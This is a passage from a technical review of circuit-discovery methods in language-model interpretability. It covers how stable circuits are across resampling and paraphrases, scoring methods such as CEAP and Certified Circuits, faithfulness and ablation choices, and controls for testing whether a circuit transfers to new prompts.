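The new datasets gave much more similar circuits than the bootstrap samples did. In Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the model on 66% of IOI prompts, while circuits from new data disagreed on only 15%. Resampling alone is unlikely to account for such a large difference, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size from the same source, and samples from a wider source should differ at least as much. The bootstrap experiment may have used fewer prompts or different data, since for IOI the researchers had both an existing dataset and a program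 that generates prompts.

Paraphrases could also produce higher overlap than bootstrap samples even if wording had a real effect on the circuit, because paraphrasing keeps every example in the dataset while bootstrapping changes how often each one counts. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher could draw samples of equal size from the original and the paraphrased prompts, then compare the overlap between circuits from the same version with the overlap between circuits from different versions.

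Many of the circuits were also too small to reveal much about how the models do the tasks. Most had between one and about 30 edges. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, five scoring methods gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and all five disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the same methods gave circuits of 5 to 20 edges with errors of 10% or 11%. Since the error hardly depended on which edges were in the circuit, it may mostly reflect what the model does when nearly everything is ablated. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuit was a single edge, which must run directly from the input to the output. Every bootstrap sample gave this same circuit, and if it were excluded, the average overlap for bootstrap resampling would be 0.50.

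The instability was confined to a small part of the model. When the researchers varied several settings at once, they obtained 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

### Nearly disjoint circuits for different templates

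An overlap of 0.80 between paraphrases seems to conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues that verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small fall into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Méloux and colleagues, paraphrases | Wu and colleagues, templates |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each circuit | Scores combined over many prompts | One prompt |
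| Task | IOI and Greater-Than | Clearest result on verb agreement |
| Change to the prompts | Rewording | Different sentence frames, some of which move the noun that determines the verb |
| Size of circuit | Mostly up to about 30 edges | Just over 700 edges in the pair they examined most closely |
| Models | GPT-2 small and two Llama models | GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M |

Averaging scores across prompts could explain much of the conflict. Suppose half the prompts in every dataset use one circuit and the other half use a circuit with no edges in common with the first. Every dataset would then give roughly the same average scores, and so the same task circuit. The overlap between datasets would be close to 1, even though prompts from different halves would have an overlap of 0. A high overlap between task circuits therefore doesn't show that individual prompts share a circuit.

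The same reasoning applies to the IOI results in GPT-2 small, where the overlap between paraphrased datasets was 0.89. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single prompts in that model depended on the order of the names and very little on the wording. If the paraphrased datasets kept the same balance of name orders, the task circuits should hardly have differed between them.

Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups of verb agreement prompts. A circuit from one prompt is a noisy estimate, but the noise affects pairs of circuits within a group as much as pairs from different groups. Wu and colleagues used the same method and circuit size throughout, and the circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Something else must therefore explain why the two groups share almost no edges, though it could be a choice between equivalent edges rather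 than a change of mechanism.

The division is less sharp in some tasks. Wu and colleagues also studied small models trained on Python code, using tasks such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They found circuits for single prompts, each with about 5% of the edges. In models without sparse weights, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.42. Random sets of edges of that size would overlap by about 0.03.

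Some of the conflict is unresolved. No verb agreement results exist for paraphrases, so nobody knows whether combined circuits would have stayed stable on the task where single-prompt circuits differed most. For IOI, Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depend on the template. But their circuits had 6,000 edges, about 300 times as many as those of Méloux and colleagues, so the two studies can't confirm or contradict each other.

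### Conductance scoring

More accurate scores should make circuits more stable. CEAP, the scoring method that Wu and colleagues developed, is based on a quantity called conductance. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in equal steps:

CEAP score = Σⱼ ∇ᵥM(xⱼ) · (zᵤ(xⱼ₊₁) − zᵤ(xⱼ)), for j = 0 to K − 1

M is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The token embeddings are x₀ for the corrupted prompt and x_K for the clean one, and those in between are blends of the two. The output of component u at step j is zᵤ(xⱼ), and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to the input of component v. Each gradient is weighted in proportion to how far the activation moves in the next step, whereas EAP-IG weights all the gradients equally.

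Wu and colleagues proved that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. This means that when the output is a sum of separate branches, the branch whose patching changes the output more always gets the larger absolute score. Conductance has this property because, as the steps become smaller, a branch's score approaches the total change in that branch between the two prompts, which is exactly the effect of patching it. EAP-IG lacks the property, so it can rank two edges in the wrong order.

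The proof doesn't guarantee the right order in a real transformer, where components interact. Ablating the edges outside a circuit also moves the activations off the path that the method used to score the edges.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of resampling by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. They found a circuit from each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this for IOI, Greater-Than and verb agreement in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, at a range of circuit sizes. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped with each other about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more.

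Wu and colleagues ran the test on each template separately, so the mix of templates could not vary between samples. This makes it a cleaner test of sampling noise than the bootstrap experiment. CEAP's circuits were more repeatable than EAP-IG's, which shows that some of EAP-IG's instability comes from its scores rather than the model. However, they were not consistently more faithful, so a method can become more repeatable without describing the model better. Wu and colleagues also used CEAP to find the differences between templates, so those differences do not depend on EAP-IG's extra noise.

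### Certified Circuits

Another approach keeps the scoring method and changes how researchers select the edges. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use repeated random deletions to find edges that do not depend on a few particular prompts:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p.
2. Find a circuit from the prompts that remain, using any discovery method.
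3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Keep an edge if the counts show with high confidence that its chance of appearing is above a threshold τ, such as 0.9.
5. Leave out all other edges, including those for which the votes are too divided to decide.

The researchers state a guarantee about edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With 99.9% confidence, the edges that the procedure has firmly included or excluded keep their status under any combination of up to r edits:

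r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. With the same τ and p = 0.99, it is 59.

The guarantee works because the random deletions usually remove the edited prompts. If the deletion probability p is 0.6, an added prompt is missing from 60% of the reduced datasets, and the circuits from those datasets stay the same. An edge that had 95% of the votes will therefore keep at least 57% (95% of 60%).

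This calculation also reveals a gap in the proof. The proof shows that an edge keeps a majority of the votes, but the procedure includes an edge only if its share of the votes is above τ. If an edge's share fell from 95% to 57%, rerunning the procedure would drop it from the circuit, so the proof does not support the claim that the certified circuit stays exactly the same.

A high deletion rate also changes what the votes measure. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts to find each language circuit, and in four of six settings they reported results with a deletion rate of p = 0.99. At that rate, a reduced dataset contains one prompt on average, so the procedure is close to finding circuits for single prompts and keeping the edges that nearly all of those circuits share.

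To see whether these circuits transfer, the researchers tested them on prompts with distracting material. In one IOI prompt, for example, one person looks around the school while the other talks about a snack. IOI-Hard uses longer prompts and more confusing distractions. They compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small and reported the size at which each kind had the highest accuracy:

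| Task, with distracting material | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit | Accuracy of certified circuit | Edges in EAP-IG circuit | Edges in certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 80% | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 30% | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate, and the Greater-Than result is impressive. But the IOI circuit needed almost half of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, and the gain on IOI-Hard was six prompts out of 100. The researchers also tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the best for each task, which gave their method more chances to score well.

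A circuit can be accurate without being faithful to the model. On IOI-Hard, the certified circuit was right on 91% of prompts and the full model on 79%, so the two must have given different answers on at least 12%. The circuit transfers in that it still does the task on the new prompts, but it does not reliably reproduce the model's answers.

Anani and colleagues tested whether the circuits themselves stayed the same in image classifiers. Circuits from 40 runs on the same images, with different random deletions, had an average overlap of 0.973, so 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the votes reliable. In a more demanding test, they found circuits again from different kinds of images. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, except on a set of images of objects outside the classifier's categories, where overlap varied widely for both methods.

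### Averaging over paraphrases

Another method tries to remove the effect of wording before it ranks the components. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, call it Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA). It needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. The researchers wrote 100 examples of each task with five paraphrases of each example, then proceeded as follows:

1. For each paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights.
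2. Average the gradients of the five paraphrases, so that effects specific to one wording tend to cancel.
3. In each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the MLP weights as another. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of each block's gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share in those directions, multiplied by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples.

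SCA ranks components rather than edges. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. These results show that SCA finds important heads, but they don't measure how much its ranking changes with the prompts.

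In GPT-2 small, rewording an example changed the gradients less than switching to another example did. Zhang and colleagues divided the typical distance between paraphrases of one example by the distance between the averages for different examples. The ratio was below 1 for every task, from 0.13 for one version of verb agreement to 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for a task about coloured objects. This is one reason circuits might be more stable under paraphrasing than under bootstrap resampling, although the gradients are for whole weight matrices, not the edges in a circuit.

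SCA averages gradients across paraphrases on the assumption that the part common to all of them is the part that matters, so it cannot show that a model uses the same circuit for every wording. If a head were essential for one wording and irrelevant to the other four, averaging would reduce its contribution to a fifth. To find out whether the wording changes the circuit, a researcher would have to look at the gradients before averaging them.

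### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers report the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples. They suggest a tentative threshold of 0.8, above which a circuit could count as stable. In their bootstrap experiments, only one of eight combinations of model and task passed, and its circuit, for verb agreement, had a single edge.

Two circuits of equal size must share 89% of their edges to reach the 0.8 overlap threshold, and if they have fewer than nine edges each, they must be identical. Circuits that contain almost the whole model will pass whatever the task, so how strict the threshold is depends on circuit size.

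If a model has many equivalent circuits, good ones can also fail the threshold. In the largest model Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from the same word band overlapped by only 0.385, so they would easily fail, even though they worked well on other bands and shared the heads known to do the copying. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all edges alike, so changes among less important edges could hide a stable core.

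A circuit that passes the test may not be the only one that would. A search that always tests heads in the same order may keep the same head from an interchangeable pair every time. Even with unlimited data, when the scores have settled and a fixed method returns the same circuit on every run, the model may still contain others that work equally well. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, which they measured, from the impossibility of singling out one circuit, which they did not test in that study.

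The threshold is therefore most useful for claims about particular edges. If a researcher claims that an edge belongs to the circuit, the circuits found on other samples should usually include it, and the share that do is more informative than an average over all edges. A claim that two kinds of prompt use different circuits doesn't need a fixed threshold. An overlap of 0.6 between the two kinds would be good evidence of a difference if circuits from different samples of the same kind overlapped by 0.9, but no evidence if those also overlapped by 0.6.

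## How to test whether a circuit transfers

Researchers disagree about how to decide whether two kinds of prompt use the same circuit. Some look for shared edges. Comparing the edge overlap between the two kinds with the overlap within each kind shows whether the kind of prompt affects which edges a search selects, but not whether a circuit found on one kind works on the other. To test that, other researchers run the circuit from one kind on the other, with everything else ablated, and check whether the model's behaviour is preserved.

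Transfer usually means that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour on new prompts, which matters more than shared edges when checking whether an explanation still holds there. Shared edges matter most when a researcher plans to alter particular connections.

### Overlap and faithfulness across tasks

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuit overlap with faithfulness across nine tasks in GPT-2 small and warned that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, then ran each circuit on the other tasks and compared its score with that of the task's own circuit.

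Over all the pairs, faithfulness across tasks correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Some correlation is expected, because circuits with almost nothing in common will usually fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits will usually succeed. At moderate levels, overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

One such pair was Capital-Country, where the model completes "Tirana, the capital of", and Hypernymy, where it completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". Their circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit scored only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than had a similar node overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other version.

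The Jaccard index also treats all edges as equally important. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block is often essential. If a circuit of 100 edges loses only this one, its overlap with the original is still 0.99, but the circuit may stop working. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by their importance scores, which would require researchers to publish the scores along with their circuits.

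Makou and colleagues (2026) found that circuits can transfer even when they share few edges. For each band of word frequency, they searched for a circuit three times, each time on a new sample of prompts. In their largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet in every model, circuits were on average 99–102% as accurate on another sample's prompts as on the prompts used to find them.

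Overlap with a published circuit can also mislead because a method can score low on it and still find a circuit that recovers most of the model's performance. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper on the CircuitKIT software, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They counted how many of each method's 15 highest-ranked components were among 15 heads from the hand-found circuit. EAP-IG had nine. CD-T, which follows the relevant part of each activation through the model, had none, although its circuit recovered at least 89% of the model's performance under both kinds of ablation they tried.

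This is weak evidence of a different mechanism. CD-T's top 15 components included all 12 of the model's MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had left running when they tested their own circuit. Those blocks can't count as matches when the reference list contains only attention heads. The circuit that Seth and colleagues tested also had more than 15 components, so it may have included some of the familiar heads ranked below the top 15.

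### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A faithfulness test also depends on which edges the researcher leaves active. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

A small graph shows how far apart they can be. It has an input, head 1, a later head 2 and an output. In the full model, head 1 adds 2 to the logit difference directly. Head 2 adds 1, based only on what it reads from head 1. With everything ablated, the logit difference is 0. A search selects the path from the input through both heads to the output:

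| Edge | Selected | Active at edge level | Active at source level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to head 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Input to output | No | No | Yes |
| Head 1 to head 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head 1 to output | No | No | Yes |
| Head 2 to output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Logit difference** | | **1** | **3** |
| **Faithfulness** | | **0.33** | **1.00** |

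The search missed the most important edge, which runs from head 1 to the output. Source-level evaluation hides this mistake because the search selected a different edge from head 1, so head 1 keeps all its connections. In this graph, source-level evaluation restores the whole model.

Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation on the strict core, the edges that appeared in the circuits for every frequency condition. Source-level evaluation, the more lenient test, raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, from about 0.12 to about 0.97. The incomplete core therefore scored higher in the largest model than the complete circuits did at edge level, where their accuracy averaged 0.88.

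Source-level evaluation can also make a circuit seem to transfer when it doesn't. If two circuits contain the same heads with different connections, it restores nearly the same edges for both, so each will seem to work on the other's prompts. For example, the IOI circuits that Nainani and colleagues built for DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts have the same 26 heads as the original, so a source-level test could hardly distinguish the three circuits.

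Makou and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing circuits across conditions must use edge-level evaluation. This is right for claims about edges. A source-level test can still support the weaker claim that the same components are enough on both kinds of prompt, as long as the researcher doesn't report its score as a score for the selected edges.

Keeping more connections does not always raise a circuit's score. Ablating whole nodes leaves more connections intact than ablating edges, but the IOI circuit scored lower with node ablation in tests by Miller and colleagues, presumably because some of the extra connections make the right answer less likely.

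### How ablation changes the result

Later work confirmed the sensitivity to ablation that Miller and colleagues had found in 2024 in circuits for IOI and two other tasks. Seth and colleagues scored six IOI circuits twice, replacing everything outside each circuit first with its activations on the corrupted prompt and then with zeros:

| Discovery method | Faithfulness with corrupted activations | Faithfulness with zeros |
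|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP, which takes a different path between the prompts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit, which learns what to keep | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EAP-GP ties for first place when activations are replaced with corrupted ones, but it comes fifth when they are replaced with zeros, and CD-T comes first. The effect of this choice also varies between models. The score of an EAP-IG circuit for IOI fell from 1.00 to 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B but hardly changed in Phi-2.

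Estimates of transfer change too. Makou and colleagues repeated their measurement of transfer efficiency, which compares how much a condition's added edges help on other kinds of prompt with how much they help on their own kind:

| Pythia model | Transfer efficiency, resampling ablation | Transfer efficiency, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 81% | 87% |
| 160 million | 93% | 96% |
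| 410 million | 96% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 94% | 84% |
| 1.4 billion | 97% | 66% |

In the three largest models, the edges' advantage on their own kind of prompt was two to four times as large with mean ablation as with resampling. It was not statistically significant with mean ablation, and the strict core barely worked in those models, so the lower figures are rough. But a researcher who used only mean ablation would have had a weaker case for a single mechanism.

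Makou and colleagues argue that the small advantage they found with resampling is a side effect of the ablation, because it disappears with zero ablation. This argument is unconvincing for the three largest models. With zero ablation, the added edges raised those models' accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on any kind of prompt, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. A result from one kind of ablation can be checked with another only if the circuit still works on its own prompts under both.

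A researcher who uses mean ablation should compute the averages over the same kind of prompt they test the circuit on, because a position that holds a name in one kind of prompt may hold a verb in another.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness on a single prompt can become very large when the full model's result is nearly the same on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one.

Wu and colleagues examined this using unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. They found a separate circuit for each verb agreement prompt, so a poor fit could not come from averaging across prompts. For one template, the circuits for most prompts scored well, but one had an unfaithfulness of about 20. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and a larger circuit scored about 80.

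Two invented prompts show how this can happen:

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.9 |
| Weak preference | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 21 |

The circuit is slightly closer to the model on the second prompt, but its faithfulness there is 21. Wu and colleagues found this pattern across verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. When the model's effect on a prompt was weak, the circuit tended to have higher unfaithfulness but a smaller gap from the model.

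Dividing by a small number is only part of their explanation. They also found that when the model's effect is stronger, the scores of the most important edges grow much more than those of minor edges, which they call selective contribution scaling. Suppose that on a strong prompt, three main edges score 1.0 each and ten minor edges score 0.05 each. A circuit of the three main edges then has 86% of the total score. If the main edges score 0.1 each and the minor edges 0.04 each on a weak prompt, the same circuit has only 43%. A circuit of fixed size therefore tends to recover a smaller share of a weak effect.

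Some transfer failures are large in absolute terms. When Wu and colleagues ran the senators circuit on the teachers prompt, for example, the gap was 0.34, which the choice of denominator can't explain. Their conclusion that the variation between prompts is largely benign is reasonable for extreme ratios with small gaps, but not for failures like this one.

It helps to average the effects before dividing. For the two invented prompts, the ratio of the averages is 0.98, while the average of the two ratios is 10.95. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when averaged, so a researcher should also report the average size of the gap.

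Even the average effect over a set of prompts can be too small to divide by. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one pair of entity-binding variants because ablating everything barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on one of them. CircuitKIT marks the score as invalid in such cases.

### A transfer matrix

A researcher can record the results of a transfer test in a matrix, with a row for each circuit and a column for each kind of prompt. Here is an invented example:

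| | Tested on A prompts | Tested on B prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found on A | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Circuit found on B | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Circuit A drops from 0.90 on its own prompts to 0.55 on B prompts. But B prompts might be harder for any circuit of this size, so the better comparison is with the circuit found on B. Rai and colleagues call the difference the shortfall:

shortfall from i to j = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

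Here f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. Both terms in each shortfall use the same prompts and the same denominator. The shortfall is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 from A to B and 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 from B to A.

The researcher then needs a noise floor, the largest shortfall that chance could easily produce. Rai and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of bootstrap samples from a variant's 200 test prompts and measured the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each sample. They set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences in faithfulness within pairs. When testing transfer between two variants, they counted it as failed if the shortfall exceeded the higher of the two variants' floors.

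With a floor of 0.05 in the invented example, transfer succeeds from B to A but fails from A to B.

One weakness of the rule is that its result depends on how good the target's own circuit is. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues' entity-binding circuit scored 0.50 on IOI with EAP-IG and 0.49 with EAP. The model's IOI circuit scored 1.06 with EAP-IG but only 0.51 with EAP, so the shortfall is 0.56 with one method and 0.02 with the other. Under EAP, the entity-binding circuit would seem to transfer to IOI because the IOI circuit is barely better.

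The rule also misses scores that are too high. S2 hacking gave the original IOI circuit a faithfulness far above 1 on TripleIO prompts, which would pass. A researcher can avoid this by comparing how far each circuit's score is from 1. In the invented example, circuit A's score on B prompts is 0.45 from 1 and circuit B's is 0.15 from 1, so the shortfall is still 0.30.

A shortfall smaller than the floor means only that the test detected no failure. Rai and colleagues' floors had a median of 0.056, but one entity-binding variant had a floor of 0.219, high enough to hide a substantial loss. The floors also account only for variation in the test prompts, because the bootstrap keeps the circuit fixed. They don't measure how much the score would change if the researcher searched for the circuit again on new prompts.

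### One-way transfer from a larger circuit

One-way transfer can occur even if the model uses the same mechanism on both kinds of prompt. Suppose ten edges carry the same signal on A prompts and B prompts, and the researcher stops adding edges once faithfulness reaches 0.85. On A prompts, the four strongest edges give a faithfulness of 0.90, so circuit A has four edges. On B prompts, the same four edges give only 0.55, so the researcher adds four more to reach 0.85, and circuit B has eight.

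Circuit B contains all of circuit A plus four more edges. On A prompts, the extra edges lower the score only slightly, to 0.88. Circuit A fails on B prompts because it lacks edges that matter more there. This would produce exactly the scores in the matrix, even though the two circuits differ only in how much of one mechanism the search kept.

To check whether circuit A fails on B prompts because it is too small, the researcher can add the next four edges from A's own ranking. If the larger circuit scores about 0.85 on B prompts, size explains the failure. If it still scores 0.55, the edges rank differently for the two kinds of prompt, and the researcher has to find out why.

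Published results also show larger circuits transferring better. Hanna and colleagues suggest that transfer from Hypernymy was one-way because of the circuit's size. The Hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and was also moderately faithful on verb agreement and a test of gender bias. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the rare-word circuits that transferred better were also larger. The circuit for the rarest band contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band.

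Every circuit in Rai and colleagues' study had 5% of the model's edges, so differences in size can't explain the one-way transfers they found. But when all circuits are the same size, one found on A prompts may be larger than necessary for those prompts and include edges that matter only for B prompts. Testing a range of sizes shows whether a result depends on the size chosen.

### Controls for a transfer test

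A sound test needs several controls, each of which rules out a different explanation of the result:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of both kinds | The circuit fits only the particular prompts used to find it |
| Equal circuit sizes | One circuit transfers better because it has more edges |
| Repeated discovery on fresh samples | The result depends on one sample or on an arbitrary choice between equivalent edges |
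| Random circuits of the same size | Almost any circuit of that size would score as well |
| A case with known different mechanisms | The test finds transfer whatever the model does |
| The full model's accuracy on the new prompts | The circuit fails because the model can't do the task there |

The held-out prompts should not be used to choose the circuit's size. Makou and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for finding circuits, choosing ACDC's threshold and testing. They chose the threshold on the mixed control condition and then applied it to every frequency band, so they could not tune it to make one band look different. Switching to the next threshold on either side changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points.

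Repeating the search can also improve the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept the edges that at least two of their three searches selected, accuracy rose by about five points and transfer efficiency hardly changed.

Random circuits are easy to beat if their edges don't connect. Each of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but the researchers did not require those sets to form paths from input to output. A random baseline can still show that a high faithfulness score means little. In Gemma-2-2B, Seth and colleagues' IOI circuit had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00 with corrupted activations, but it scored only 1.2 times as high as random circuits of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit scored 7.2 times as high. The random circuits should also be tested on the new prompts, because a set of edges that works almost anywhere will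 seem to transfer.

To test a method on mechanisms known to differ, a researcher can use two unrelated tasks, as Rai and colleagues did, or train a small model on two rules that rely on different components, as Makou and colleagues did. The EAP circuits for entity binding and IOI show why this test is necessary. If a method finds transfer between those tasks, then finding transfer between two IOI templates with the same method is weak evidence that the templates share a mechanism.

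Before interpreting a circuit's failure on new prompts, the researcher should check how well the full model does on them. GPT-2 small chose the right name on about 99% of Rai and colleagues' standard IOI prompts. Its accuracy fell to 68.4% when an extra clause mentioned the indirect object again, and to 60.8% when the prompt named three people. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got all of these prompts right. If a circuit fails on the three-person prompts in Llama, it has missed something the model does reliably. GPT-2 small often gets those prompts wrong, so the researcher should score the circuit separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

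## Whether the answer depends on the parts a circuit is built from

A model can use the same attention head in different ways on two prompts. A researcher who compares circuits by their heads will count this as a match, but one who compares edges or single neurons may find a difference. Some of the disagreement about transfer could therefore come from the size of the parts that researchers compare.

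The evidence on IOI fits this explanation. Nainani and colleagues, who argue for one circuit, found the same heads with extra edges. Franco and colleagues, who argue for several circuits, compared edges and signals. Their families of prompts became less distinct when they compared only heads and MLP blocks.

But size can't explain the whole disagreement. Makou and colleagues built circuits from edges between heads and MLP blocks, as did Rai and colleagues. Makou and colleagues' circuits usually transferred between word bands, while Rai and colleagues' circuits often failed to transfer between task variants, so the kind of change to the prompt probably matters too.

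### Reuse of heads, blocks and neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared circuits built from large and small parts on the same prompts. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. The five models were versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The coarse circuits were sets of heads and whole MLP blocks, of which each model had between 234 and 1,188. The fine circuits were sets of single MLP neurons, of which each model had at least 229,000.

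For each task, they took 1,000 prompts, scored every part on each prompt, and kept the top K% as that prompt's circuit. They then built a consensus circuit, S_P, from the parts that appeared in at least a share P of the per-prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a per-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = average over prompts i of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

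Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, and the vertical bars mean the number of parts in a set. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. With P = 50%, the consensus circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 0.67. With P = 100%, only a and b remain, and reuse falls to 0.5.

Li and Subramani also tested whether a consensus circuit is specific to its task. They zero-ablated the circuit and measured the loss in accuracy on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is ablated, the gap is 2 points.

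They scored the parts with EAP-IG and with RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass back through the model. With K = 10% and P = 50%, the results were:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

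The component circuits recur across prompts but are not specific to one task. The neuron circuits are mostly specific to their task but cover very little of what matters on each prompt. Mean ablation gave similar specificity gaps.

If a method picked 10% of the neurons at random for each prompt, almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. The 3.9% reuse is therefore small but not due to chance. For most tasks, ablating the recurring neurons also did more damage than ablating random ones. IOI was an exception, and its accuracy did not change when Li and Subramani ablated its neuron circuit.

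A researcher could therefore use the same model and prompts to argue either that a task has one circuit or that nearly every prompt has its own. Both descriptions can be accurate. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, reuse on addition was 4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found neuron-level heuristics that would suggest this pattern. Using different neurons for different sums does not by itself mean that the model has changed its method.

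### Parts that every task needs

Components are reused so often partly because a model has few large parts. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% contains 24. Its 26 MLP blocks usually outrank the heads. On addition, the average per-prompt circuit had 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives an overlap of about 0.85 or more regardless of the prompts.

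The same blocks also appeared in the circuits for unrelated tasks. With EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Reuse of a component can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose an early MLP block converts tokens into a form that the rest of the model can use. The model uses that block for every IOI template, but also for addition. Finding the block in the circuits for two IOI templates therefore doesn't show that the model predicts the name in the same way on both.

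Overlap between templates therefore needs a second baseline, the overlap between unrelated tasks. If two IOI templates overlap by 0.60, and IOI and addition overlap by 0.56, very little of the similarity between the templates is specific to IOI.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that belonged to all six consensus circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to digits in addition problems, truth values in logic problems and names in IOI. The model seems to reuse this second head for a similar purpose across tasks, but finding the relevant words is too general a function to explain much about how the model does any one task.

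Reuse can be high even before a model has learned a task. In OLMo-2-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, components recurred most within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on four of the six tasks. Reuse then declined over most of the rest of the main training run.

Equal damage across tasks does not prove that a circuit has no task-specific parts, because ablating nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will probably break it on any task. Li and Subramani therefore ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

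This objection applies less to Merullo and colleagues' finding that IOI heads are reused, because they compared only attention heads and also tested what the shared heads do.

### Scores summed over token positions

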